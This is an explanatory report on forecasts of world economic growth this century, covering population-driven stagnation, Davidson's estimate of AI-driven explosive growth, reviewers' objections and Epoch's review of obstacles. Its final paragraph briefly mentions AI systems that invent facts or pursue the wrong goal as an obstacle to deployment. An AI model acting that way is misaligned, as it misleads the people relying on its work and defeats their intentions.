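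More recent evidence complicates the explanation. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) examined 45 years of US firms' patents and found that patents per researcher had risen, while growth unrelated to patenting had declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, so this doesn't refute Bloom and colleagues. If Fort and colleagues are right, though, the slowdown is still real but may not come from a shortage of ideas, and the number of researchers would be a poorer guide to future growth.

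Along with technology, rising education and a growing share of people in work have increased output per person, but neither can rise forever. The For Our Posterity blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* includes an estimate that about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% yearly growth in the United States since the 1950s came from changes that must eventually end, including the growing share of people who do research. By this estimate, only about 0.3% a year is sustainable, and even that requires a growing population.

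### A shrinking population

The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Population would then grow by an average of about 0.3% a year between now and 2100. If researchers remained a constant share of the population, technology growth would fall toward 0.1% a year.

Earlier UN projections assumed that fertility would recover to about 1.75 children per woman in countries where it had fallen below the replacement level of 2.1. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, a 2020 forecast, criticises the UN for leaving out countries where fertility had stayed low, such as South Korea and Thailand, when it fitted its model of recovery. In the paper's main projection, world population peaks at 9.7 billion in 2064 and falls to 8.8 billion by 2100.

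Most growth models assume that population is constant or rising. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens if it falls indefinitely, and finds that living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. The equation above shows why. As the number of researchers shrinks, each year adds less to *A*^*β* than the year before, and the additions sum to a finite total. If research effort shrinks at a rate *η* and technology starts out growing at *g*, then

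final level of technology / starting level = (1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*)

With *β* at 3.1 and *g* at 1.3%, technology cannot rise above 1.7 times its starting level if effort shrinks by 1% a year, or above 2.0 times if it shrinks by 0.5%. Jones also finds that if governments delay good policy, even the best remaining course can lead to the same outcome.

This makes population growth and growth per person statistically dependent. Gillingham and colleagues estimated a separate distribution for each, with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points for population growth. If Jones is right, scenarios with the fewest people would also tend to have the slowest growth per person, so drawing from the two distributions independently would make total output look less uncertain than it is. The effect is slow, however, and most of it would come after 2100.

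### How far the replies go

Jones himself offers one reply, "finding new Einsteins", to the case for stagnation. Many people in China and India who could have become researchers never had the chance, and barriers kept many women from becoming inventors. If more people from these groups enter research, the number of researchers could keep growing long after the population stops growing.

The equation limits how much this can help. A tenfold increase in research effort would let effort grow 4% a year for about 58 years, which would postpone the slowdown for most of this century, but growth would then slow as before. The level of technology would end up about 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been. More education has a similar limit, since people can't spend an ever larger part of their lives in school.

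Another reply is that the equation is wrong. In Paul Romer's 1990 theory, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. But the theory also implies that more researchers produce faster growth, and growth did not speed up when their number rose 23-fold. Later theories, including those of Pietro Peretto, one of the ten economists in the 2019–2020 survey, avoid this problem. In these theories, a larger population develops more kinds of products, so research per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. A stable population would then be enough to sustain growth.

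The evidence from computer chips counts against this reply, because the extra researchers there were all working on one kind of product. The theories also require the number of products to rise almost exactly in proportion to population. But growth per person in the leading countries has stayed near 2% through large changes in population growth, which supports them. Davidson puts 75% of his weight on semi-endogenous theory, which leaves a substantial chance that growth never fades. Jones mentions another way to avoid stagnation, AI that does the work of researchers, but that belongs to a different case of the mixture.

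### Fades, depressions and catastrophes

"Stagnation" could mean a slow fade, in which growth approaches zero but people keep getting a little richer. Semi-endogenous theory predicts this. If research effort stopped growing today, technology would still grow by an average of 0.6% a year over the next 75 years. A slow fade is easy to miss in a forecast of average growth. Even if growth per person held at 2% until 2060 and then stopped completely, the average from 2010 to 2100 would be 1.1%, which is fairly ordinary on the survey's curve. The survey and the model of 113 countries both include slow fades, mostly in the part of the distribution between zero and 1.5%. Neither gives a separate probability for growth close to zero at the end of the century, which a forecaster of stagnation would want to know.

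A long depression is worse, because people are poorer at the end than at the start. This has happened in individual countries, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where output per person fell by 2.4% a year between 1954 and 2004, a total loss of about 70%. When Müller and his co-authors forecast each country from its own history alone, the 67% interval for many poorer countries includes fifty years of stagnation or collapse. Forecasting the countries together removes much of that risk from the results, partly because the combined model assumes that poor countries eventually catch up.

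For the world as a whole, the survey's curve gives a 3% chance of a century-long decline, and a normal curve fitted to the model's interval gives about 2%. Both figures are guesses, because neither the economists' percentiles nor the data determine the shape of the tail, and mixing the early answers raised the survey's figure to 7%. A depression that began in 2040 and ended with a full recovery by 2100 wouldn't show up in the average growth rate. AI doesn't remove the lower tail. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also included one in their forecasts for rapid AI progress.

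These forecasts mostly leave out catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than any since 1900. The statistical model can't estimate their frequency from a period in which none occurred. Economists answering a survey could allow for them, and respondents to the 2019–2020 survey were asked to describe the futures behind their lowest figures. But an event with a 5% chance need not change a respondent's 10th percentile at all. Output per person is also a poor measure of catastrophes, because it can rise after a disaster that kills many people but leaves farms and machines intact, as it probably did in parts of Europe after the Black Death. As with extinction, forecasters have to give catastrophe a separate probability, taken from another source.

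## Davidson's 2021 estimate: two probabilities multiplied

To complete the mixture, a forecaster needs the probability that advanced AI arrives in time to affect growth this century and the probability that growth explodes if it does. Davidson estimated both in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI capable of making the world economy grow by 20–30% a year would arrive by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such a forecast.

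He concluded that it didn't. In his main text he puts more than 30% on sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time, and more than one third on explosive growth following if it does:

0.30 × 1/3 = 0.10

Both inputs are lower bounds, so the result, "more than 10%", is a lower bound too. Davidson's best guess, worked out in Appendix G, is about 30%, though he says it might have been 15% or 60% on a different day. He is confident only that explosive growth, ordinary growth and stagnation each have a probability of more than 10%.

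### Three stories

Davidson begins with three broad views of growth, which he calls stories. The standard story extends the steady growth of output per person in the leading countries since about 1870. It covers anything from a marked slowdown to a rise in growth to 4% a year. The explosive growth story extends the much longer acceleration of world output. Roodman's model does this and predicts an explosion around 2043. People who accept the ignorance story trust neither trend. They think nobody knows why growth sped up or why it then held steady, so nobody should confidently expect an explosion or rule one out.

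Based on the raw data alone, Davidson gives some weight to both trends. He leans toward the standard story for the near future because its data are more recent and more reliable. Over longer periods, he leans increasingly toward the explosive story because it draws on a longer record.

Davidson then gives the standard story more weight because of expert opinion. No economist in Christensen's survey gave a growth forecast with a 90th percentile above 6% a year. But the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant they had studied the subject but not specialised in it. Nobody had shown them the long record of acceleration or asked them about explosive growth, so Davidson discounts their answers somewhat.

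He also considers seven tests in which the economist William Nordhaus searched US data for signs of an approaching explosion in wages, productivity and investment. Five found none, and the other two found trends so slow that they would lead to an explosion only around 2100. These results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his probability for 2050–2100, because he doesn't know how many years before an explosion such signs would appear.

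Growth theory had a larger effect, and it counted against steady growth. Many models produce a constant growth rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value. In one that he analyses, from 1962, the stock of machines *K* grows like this:

growth rate of *K* = *cK*^(*α* + *η* − 1) − *d*

Here *α* measures how much extra machines add to output when technology stays the same, *η* measures how much technology improves as machines accumulate, *d* is the rate at which machines wear out, and *c* combines the savings rate with other constants. If *α* + *η* is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is constant. Growth keeps rising if the sum is slightly above 1 and fades if it is slightly below. Nothing in the model pushes the sum toward 1, and a century of steady growth is consistent with a sum of 0.99, 1 or 1.01.

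Peretto's theory, in which new firms absorb the extra research, was the best attempt Davidson found to avoid this problem. But Peretto told him that changing one exponent in the model from 1 to 0.9 would end its steady growth. Davidson came to think that steady 2% growth might well be temporary, so he took both slower and faster growth more seriously.

### How one theory raises both tails

Davidson prefers the semi-endogenous theory of steady growth, in which ideas get harder to find and a growing population makes up for it. He gives about a 75% probability that population growth is the ultimate cause of steady growth since 1900. The theory implies stagnation without advanced AI, because population growth is slowing. It also implies explosive growth with advanced AI, because the number of researchers would no longer depend on the number of people.

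If AI systems did the research and produced the goods, including more AI systems, research effort would grow with output again, as it did before the demographic transition.

Harder ideas could in principle stop this feedback, so its strength matters. Let *β* be, as in the last section, the measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and let *ℓ* be the percentage by which output rises when land and other fixed inputs rise by 1%. In a simplified version of the models in Davidson's appendix, growth keeps accelerating if

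*β* × *ℓ* < 1

With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for *β*, the condition holds if *ℓ* is below about 0.32. Davidson finds that realistic values generally lead to acceleration.

If AI replaces only researchers and people remain indispensable in producing goods, the condition in the same model becomes *β* < 1. Growth then fades, because 3.1 is far above that limit. Growth also fades if AI produces the goods but people still do the research, as long as fixed inputs matter at all. Davidson therefore has good reason to require AI that speeds up automation across production, research and the introduction of new technology.

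### The probabilities in Appendix G

To think about the effects of AI, Davidson imagines a simple case in which robots can each replace one human worker in any job, at lower cost. He doesn't require such robots to exist at the outset. He thinks the virtual worker, his benchmark for advanced AI, would probably lead to them quickly.

He sets a deadline of 2080 for the virtual worker. In the growth models he studied, it could take a few decades for growth to reach 30% even with AI robots, because the economy first has to build enough of them. He considers this deadline cautious and expects the delay to be years, not decades. To estimate the probability of meeting it, he averages three sources:

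| Source | Probability by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast of when people can afford enough computing power | 50% | 0.70 |
| A survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| His own earlier study of comparable technologies | 15% | 0.15 |
| Weighted average | 44%, which he rounds to 45% | |

Cotra's low, central and high estimates were 40%, 70% and 90%. Davidson chose a figure near the bottom of that range, partly because he suspected that explosive growth would also need human-level robotics. The researchers' 45% is an average of their answers to two questions. They gave about 60% when asked about machines doing every task and, by Davidson's extrapolation, roughly 30% when asked about machines doing every occupation. Davidson's own study had a low estimate of 4% and a high estimate of 30%.

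Next he asks whether AI robots would tend to produce explosive growth if no unforeseen obstacle prevented it. He starts from 80%, his weight on theories in which new ideas are the ultimate source of growth, including semi-endogenous theory. He raises the figure to 90% because several other theories also imply explosive growth, then lowers it to 80% because all the theories may be unreliable in an economy that doesn't need human workers. He then gives a 25% chance to an unforeseen obstacle, which leaves a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75) that AI robots would produce explosive growth.

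If an obstacle does appear, Davidson thinks there is an 80% chance that growth passes 5% before it does, partly because large countries have grown faster than that. China's output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. If AI robots don't tend to produce explosive growth, he gives stagnation and ordinary growth a 50% chance each. Without advanced AI, he gives a 2% chance of explosive growth from another cause, such as computer emulations of human brains, and says 5–10% would also be reasonable.

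Multiplying along each path gives the whole distribution for growth in world output per person:

| What happens | Calculation | Probability | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives and nothing holds growth back | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
| AI arrives, an obstacle stops growth above 5% | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 7.2% | 5–30% |
| AI arrives, an obstacle stops growth below 5% | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 1.8% | Ordinary |
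| AI arrives without a tendency to explosion, growth holds up | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Ordinary |
| AI arrives without a tendency to explosion, growth fades | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Stagnation |
| No such AI, but growth explodes anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No such AI, growth holds up | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Ordinary |
| No such AI, growth fades | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Stagnation |

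The totals are 28% for explosive growth, 7% for growth of 5–30%, 25% for ordinary growth and 40% for stagnation. Davidson publishes rounded figures of about 30%, 8%, 25% and 40%, which therefore add up to more than 100%. Stagnation is the most probable outcome, while the continuation of recent growth, which most official forecasts assume, has a probability of only 25%. No path includes a collapse of civilisation, so all four figures are best read as assuming that none occurs.

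Davidson's preference for idea-based theories raises the probability of both explosive growth and stagnation. If he had put 50% on semi-endogenous theory instead of 75%, and 55% on idea-based theories instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, the probability of explosive growth would have been 20% instead of 28%, and that of stagnation 32% instead of 40%. The lost probability would have gone to the outcomes in between.

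### AI that does only some tasks

Davidson assigns a 75% probability to the theory that implies stagnation without advanced AI, but the last line of the table uses 65% for that outcome. He subtracts ten points because AI that falls short of replacing workers might still help keep growth up.

He bases his view of partial automation mainly on a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which output depends on many tasks and each is essential. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, but automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year has a lasting effect, and if the fraction is large enough, growth could reach 30%. Any task that people still have to do, like the bricklaying in the earlier example, holds back the rest. Davidson thinks this could explain why a century of automation hasn't raised the growth rate.

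But people might find ways to reorganise work so that it no longer needs such a task. Davidson accepts that growth could rise substantially, at least for a time, without full automation, but his calculation doesn't fully reflect this. His 7% probability of growth between 5% and 30% comes entirely from cases in which the virtual worker arrives but an obstacle then limits growth. If more limited AI quadrupled output per person over 25 years, growth would average 5.7% a year, yet none of his paths without advanced AI leads to growth that high. His probability for this middle range is therefore probably too low.

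### Why the second probability has to be conditional

The 60% in Davidson's product is the probability of explosive growth given that advanced AI arrives in time. The overall probability of explosive growth this century, 28% on the same figures, already accounts for the chance that AI doesn't arrive. Multiplying 28% by 45% would count that chance twice and give 13%.

The two probabilities should also refer to the same event, but Davidson's 45% is for a virtual worker, while his 60% is for robots that can do any job. He assumes that the first would soon lead to the second. He calls this only probable but treats it as certain in the calculation. If he gave it an 80% chance, the product would fall from 27% to 22%. He also notes that less capable AI might be enough for explosive growth, which would raise the product.

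Dividing a question into steps can also change the answer. Davidson says he would have chosen about 75% instead of 60% if he had estimated that probability directly, without splitting it into a tendency and an obstacle. The overall probability of explosive growth would then have been 35%.

### An illustration: a mean of 4.8% and a median of 2%

This invented example gives 30% growth a weight of 10%, the lower bound from Davidson's main text, and gives 2% growth the rest:

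| Case | Weight | Growth per year | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| Growth as usual | 90% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| Mixture | 100% | Median 2% | Mean 4.8% |

The median would stay at 2% even if the weight on explosive growth rose to 49%, by which point the mean would be 15.7%.

The mean growth rate is also a poor guide to the average size of the future economy. At a steady 4.8%, an economy would be 3.2 times as large after 25 years. In the mixture, it has a 90% chance of being 1.6 times as large and a 10% chance of being 706 times as large. The average is 72 times, almost all of which comes from the 10% case.

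The median of Davidson's own distribution is just as uninformative about the tail. It lies in the ordinary growth range of 1.5% to 5%, even though he considers explosive growth slightly more probable than ordinary growth.

### What the reviewers said

Davidson published comments from eight reviewers, some of whom had read earlier drafts. The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath made the most detailed challenge. He thought the study too readily assumed that higher productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) would lead to higher output. People have responded to higher productivity partly by working less, and Vollrath expects them to do so again. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of that reached wages, living standards would double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 could retire at 35. If people reduced the labour and capital they supplied in proportion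 to the productivity gains, output might not rise at all.

This objection is strongest while production still needs people. Once AI robots did the work, it would matter much less if people retired early or chose more leisure. The supply of capital could still limit growth, because somebody has to keep investing the proceeds in more robots instead of spending them.

Vollrath also argued that explosive growth would slow itself by changing how people spend. People want a mixture of goods, so when one becomes very cheap, they spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the goods that improve most slowly come to make up most of the economy. Suppose productivity grows by 50% a year for one good and 10% for another, and people buy the two in fixed proportions. If they start by spending equally on both, growth is 27% in the first year but only 11% in the eleventh.

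Davidson replied that the average person in the world has about a sixth of the average US income, so world output could grow sixfold before anyone needs to want more than Americans already have. Vollrath called this a good counterargument and said it might delay the effect of demand for a long time. But at 30% growth a year, a sixfold rise takes about seven years, and Davidson's detailed definition requires more than ten.

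Davidson added that some people already have incomes ten to a thousand times the US average. Vollrath found this less convincing because the very rich invest most of their money and spend much of the rest on things that take a lot of labour, such as handmade suits. He accepted a third example, though, which was military competition, where countries might spend more on something as it became cheaper.

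Vollrath estimated that if AI could replace people in all tasks, the chance of explosive growth would be roughly zero for output and perhaps 20% for productivity. Replacing Davidson's 60% with zero lowers the total probability to about 1%, all of it from causes other than AI. Replacing it with 20% gives 10%, but that is the probability of explosive growth in productivity rather than output. Vollrath and Davidson disagree very little about whether AI could speed up research, which Vollrath considered the best argument for explosive growth.

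Vollrath also objected to the framing. He gave the example of his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. He argued that a theory of how bodies develop is a better guide than extrapolation. For the economy, he thought 1–4% growth should be the starting point, with the burden of proof on anyone predicting more. Davidson answered that he had meant to present two competing trends, not to make explosive growth the default, and he revised his abstract.

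In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones whose work on stagnation appears above) described the study as balanced and thought-provoking. Davidson later acknowledged in a forum discussion that two reviewers, including Benjamin Jones, gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did, and said he still disagreed. Another reviewer accepted that AI might cause explosive growth but doubted that it would last.

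Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, questioned the use of gross world product as the measure, calling it "anthropocentric". He suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it trades with does not. A forecaster would then have to decide whether to count what AI systems produce for one another. If world output includes only what people consume or invest, an explosion in growth could be almost entirely missing from the statistics.

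Davidson reports that Garfinkel disputes the history behind the second factor, arguing that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution. If so, the long-run record gives less support to idea-based theories, and Davidson's starting figure of 80% looks too high. The twentieth-century evidence would remain, but human labour was never accumulable in that period, so this evidence can't directly show what happens when labour is accumulable. Philip Trammell, another reviewer, found an error in a proof of one of the conditions for accelerating growth and supplied a corrected version.

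### If only the timing changes

The first probability has become outdated faster than the second. In 2021, forecasts of the chance of human-level AI by 2100 ranged from 20% in Davidson's earlier study to 80% from Cotra, who worked at the same organisation. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a later simulation that takes its inputs from Davidson's beliefs, gives an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100.

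This isn't a direct replacement for his 45%, because full automation is a stricter requirement than a virtual worker and the deadline is twenty years later. The later deadline probably explains only a small part of the difference, since Cotra's central estimate rose by only about ten points between 2080 and 2100. The simulation also uses Davidson's own inputs, so it isn't an independent check on his judgement.

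The table shows how his results change when only the probability of advanced AI varies. The middle columns keep the other numbers from Appendix G. The last column uses the lower bound of one third from his main text and excludes growth explosions without AI.

| Chance that advanced AI arrives in time | Explosive growth | Stagnation | Explosive growth, if the second factor is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
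| 15% (his study of comparable technologies) | 11% | 56% | 5% |
| 30% (lower bound in his main text) | 19% | 48% | 10% |
| 45% (Appendix G) | 28% | 40% | 15% |
| 70% (Cotra's central estimate) | 43% | 26% | 23% |
| 89% (later simulation) | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | 10% | 33% |

Replacing 45% with 89% nearly doubles the probability of explosive growth and cuts the probability of stagnation by more than half. Even if faster progress made AI's arrival certain, the probability of explosive growth would rise only from 54% to 60%.

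Holding the second factor fixed is also a strong assumption. An early arrival leaves more time before 2100 for growth to speed up, which should raise the second factor. But if AI systems become able to do most remote work and world growth stays near 3%, the case for some unforeseen obstacle gets stronger. With the first factor at 89%, choosing 60% rather than one third for the second raises the result by 24 percentage points, and Davidson says he did very little research on the obstacles that could decide that choice.

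## The Epoch review of 2023: the range of tasks, regulation and other obstacles

Two years after Davidson's estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu studied those obstacles in detail. They assume that advanced AI exists and ask what could still keep world growth below 30% a year. They think explosive growth is about as likely as not if such AI arrives this century. Their calculations are more useful than that judgment because they show how slowly automation would have to spread, or how many tasks people would have to keep doing, for growth to stay below 30%.

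### Three arguments for explosive growth

One argument rests on increasing returns, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output. With AI workers, every important input can grow along with output, as in Davidson's models, and growth keeps accelerating if

*r* + *d* > 1

Here *r* is the long-run response of technology to research effort, which Bloom and colleagues estimate at about 0.32, and *d* is the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1% and technology stays the same. So *d* only has to exceed 0.68, which means that an economy with twice as many machines, buildings and AI workers would have to produce at least 60% more. Erdil and Besiroglu cite studies that estimate *d* to be well above 0.68.

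This is Davidson's condition in a different form, so the two studies' agreement isn't independent confirmation. The condition also doesn't determine when growth will pass 30%. If growth keeps accelerating it will get there eventually, but that could take ten years or two hundred.

The argument from digital workers works even if technology stands still. As with the machines that make more machines in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, what matters is how cheaply an economy can build them. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

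cost of one AI worker < $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate the cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 2023 prices that comes to $15,000, and the economy would have to save about 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done.

This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, as is also credible, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Computing prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so waiting eight years would make up the difference. A bigger problem is that the estimate leaves out robots. An industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and adding one to each $15,000 AI worker would raise the required saving rate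 to 83%. The argument is much stronger for office work than for physical work, unless robots become far cheaper.

The remaining argument is that a level effect could be large and quick enough to make growth explosive for a while. This argument doesn't require AI to do everything, so it best illustrates how the range of tasks affects a forecast.

### How much partial automation would add

Suppose output depends on many tasks. The elasticity of substitution between them, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If *σ* is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output. Erdil and Besiroglu use a related number, *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*, which is negative in this case and becomes more negative as tasks become harder to substitute for one another.

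If people keep a fraction *f* of the tasks, and AI does all the others in practically unlimited quantities, output rises by the factor

*f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*)

With 10% of tasks left to people and *ρ* = −1 (an elasticity of 1/2), the exponent is −2 and output rises 100-fold. With 25% of tasks left and *ρ* = −2 (an elasticity of 1/3), the exponent is −1.5 and output rises 8-fold.

The factor is the product of two effects. First, the automated tasks no longer limit output, which alone would raise it 10-fold in the first example and 2-fold in the second. Second, people and equipment move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If a tenth of the tasks remain, each gets ten times as many workers as before, which multiplies output by another ten. If a quarter remain, the move multiplies output by four.

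Whether such a rise counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes:

| Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 17.5 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold (*f* = 10%, *ρ* = −1) | 58% a year | 30% a year | 12% a year |
| 8-fold (*f* = 25%, *ρ* = −2) | 23% a year | 13% a year | 5% a year |

The 8-fold rise would have to happen within about eight years to average 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of their three arguments and give several reasons for caution. Nobody knows what *f* will be, and it might stay large even with very capable AI, because it includes any task that AI could do only at a higher cost than a person. The assumption of unlimited quantities is also generous. If AI added only nine times as much input to each task as people provide now, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that the world's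 computers in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

### Why the last tasks matter most

The averages in the table hide how unevenly growth would be spread over those years. Each newly automated task frees workers for the tasks that remain, and the fewer tasks remain, the more each one gains. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks at a steady pace over 40 years, with *ρ* = −1. Average growth is 12%, but the formula gives this path:

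| Year | Tasks people still do at the start of the year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 20 | 57% | 8% |
| 30 | 35% | 14% |
| 35 | 24% | 22% |
| 38 | 17% | 33% |
| 40 | 12% | 50% |

Growth passes 30% only in the last three years. That would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year definition of explosive growth but fall well short of the ten years in Davidson's detailed definition.

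The path also shows why a few tasks that are hard to automate matter so much. If AI never took over the last 25% of tasks, growth would peak at just under 20% and then stop. Automating 90% of tasks instead of 75% would therefore turn a very fast expansion into an explosion. No one could tell from the early years which of the two would follow, because those years are the same in both cases.

### The weak-link argument

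Economists who doubt explosive growth use the same kind of model but draw a different conclusion from it. Davidson based his view of partial automation on the 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which allows for explosive growth if AI takes over the production of both goods and ideas. But Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise the period before then, when slowly improving tasks make up a growing share of the economy and hold growth down, much as in Vollrath's argument about demand.

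Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much the slow tasks, which they call "weak links", would limit the gains from automation. They calculate that if AI did everything that software now does, in infinite quantities and at no cost, US output would rise by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. They also consider automating half of all labour, roughly the work people do at a computer, which receives a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by 18%.

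Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article, gives a similar figure of 19% for replacing half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% if the elasticity is 0.2, so the effects of a larger automated share and a lower elasticity almost cancel out.

These gains are far smaller than Erdil and Besiroglu's 8-fold and 100-fold rises, partly because Jones and Tonetti assume that AI automates far fewer tasks. They also leave out the second effect described above, because in their calculation the workers whose tasks AI takes over don't move to other work. If all of them did, and were as good at it as the people already there, automating a third of the economy would raise output by 78% instead of 18%. The actual gain would probably fall between the two and depend on how much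 time had passed, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a month but a labour force can change a great deal over twenty years.

Moving workers to the tasks AI can't do raises output most when few such tasks are left. If AI does 95% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and 72-fold if they all do. Over twenty years, these increases are equivalent to annual growth of 7% and 24%.

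### What the simulations add

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold. In their model, output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They base the speed of this feedback on US history. They estimate that machines in the private sector have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs since 1950, and that the gap in the computer industry has been 9.5 points a year since 1987.

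If AI continues the pattern of the private sector, growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. It makes almost no difference before 2100 whether AI will eventually be able to do every task.

If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer version of this simulation, which Jones (2026) presented in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's model, which is designed around weak links, also has a case with almost no acceleration this century. They regard the two cases as extremes and expect something in between, but they don't attach probabilities to either.

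The historical estimates behind these results are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to research lists of tasks in each industry and find out which ones machines had taken over and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If tasks moved to machines at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, the private-sector gap could be as small as 0.1 points instead of 3.6.

The elasticity is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a survey of studies that puts it between 0.45 and 0.87, which corresponds to *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies measure how easily machines replace workers across the economy, not how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms hand more tasks to machines, so machines and workers can look fairly interchangeable even if the tasks are not. This is a good reason to take values below 0.45 seriously, and it makes the review's 100-fold example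 look optimistic.

Other critics accept low elasticities but question the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity between tasks will stop mattering once people no longer do any of the scarce ones. It predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The growth forecast depends almost entirely on the date for robots, which is based largely on AI's rapid progress on computer-based tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough.

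### The nine obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each obstacle is to block explosive growth once advanced AI exists. They use "unlikely" for a probability of 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

| Obstacle | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | What blocking would require |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Strict limits across most of the world for decades |
| Inputs that cannot be accumulated | 10–33% | Shortages of land, energy or equipment early in the expansion |
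| Slow automation | 10–33% | Many decades between the first large effects and full automation |
| Alignment problems | 10–33% | AI too unreliable to work without people in a large share of tasks |
| Mismeasurement | 10–33% | Large statistical errors that all hide growth |
| Harder research | 1–10% | Much lower returns to research, and no boom from AI workers alone |
| Preference for human work | 1–10% | Customers who insist on people for a large share of what they buy |
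| Record of past technologies | 1–10% | AI that matters no more to growth than electricity did |
| Physical limits | 1–10% | Limits far tighter than any that physicists know of |

Davidson gave a 25% chance to all unforeseen obstacles together, which falls within the range for regulation alone. His figure looks low unless the obstacles largely overlap.

One argument is that a shortage of fixed inputs, such as land and energy, could prevent explosive growth. The growth rate rose about 30-fold after farming began, until the demographic transition stopped it from rising further. From that one example, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that some other obstacle will intervene before the growth rate rises another tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu lower this estimate after looking at likely obstacles. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is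 built up, and the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Even without more efficient technology, the economy could expand close to 100-fold. That would take about 17 years at 30% growth, so these limits could end explosive growth without preventing it from starting.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, land limits growth even when machines can do all the work. Long-run growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. That share is now below 5%. If technology grows by 1.3% a year, a 5% share gives annual growth of 26% and a 10% share gives 13%. When labour is the fixed input and receives two-thirds of income, the same division gives about 2%, roughly the growth rate of rich countries today. If land is harder to replace than the model assumes, its share will rise as machines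 multiply, and growth will slow.

Slow automation is a more direct threat to the level-effect argument. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years is only 12% a year. Robotics is the most likely cause of such a delay, since general physical work may need far more data and computing power than office work. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that full automation could require up to 10 billion times as much training compute as AI's first noticeable effects on the economy, and they expect developers to achieve that increase within 30 to 40 years. They also find it hard to imagine full automation without at least a brief growth explosion, because growth speeds up near the end, as in the 40-year example. That reply assumes that full automation eventually happens.

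Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, could prevent explosive growth. A company may not want to run a factory or a law firm with AI that invents facts or pursues the wrong goal, however capable it is. If people had to supervise or make decisions in 25% of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 1/3, output could still rise 8-fold, but probably not fast enough for explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, lists alignment, regulation and slow automation as the three strongest objections.

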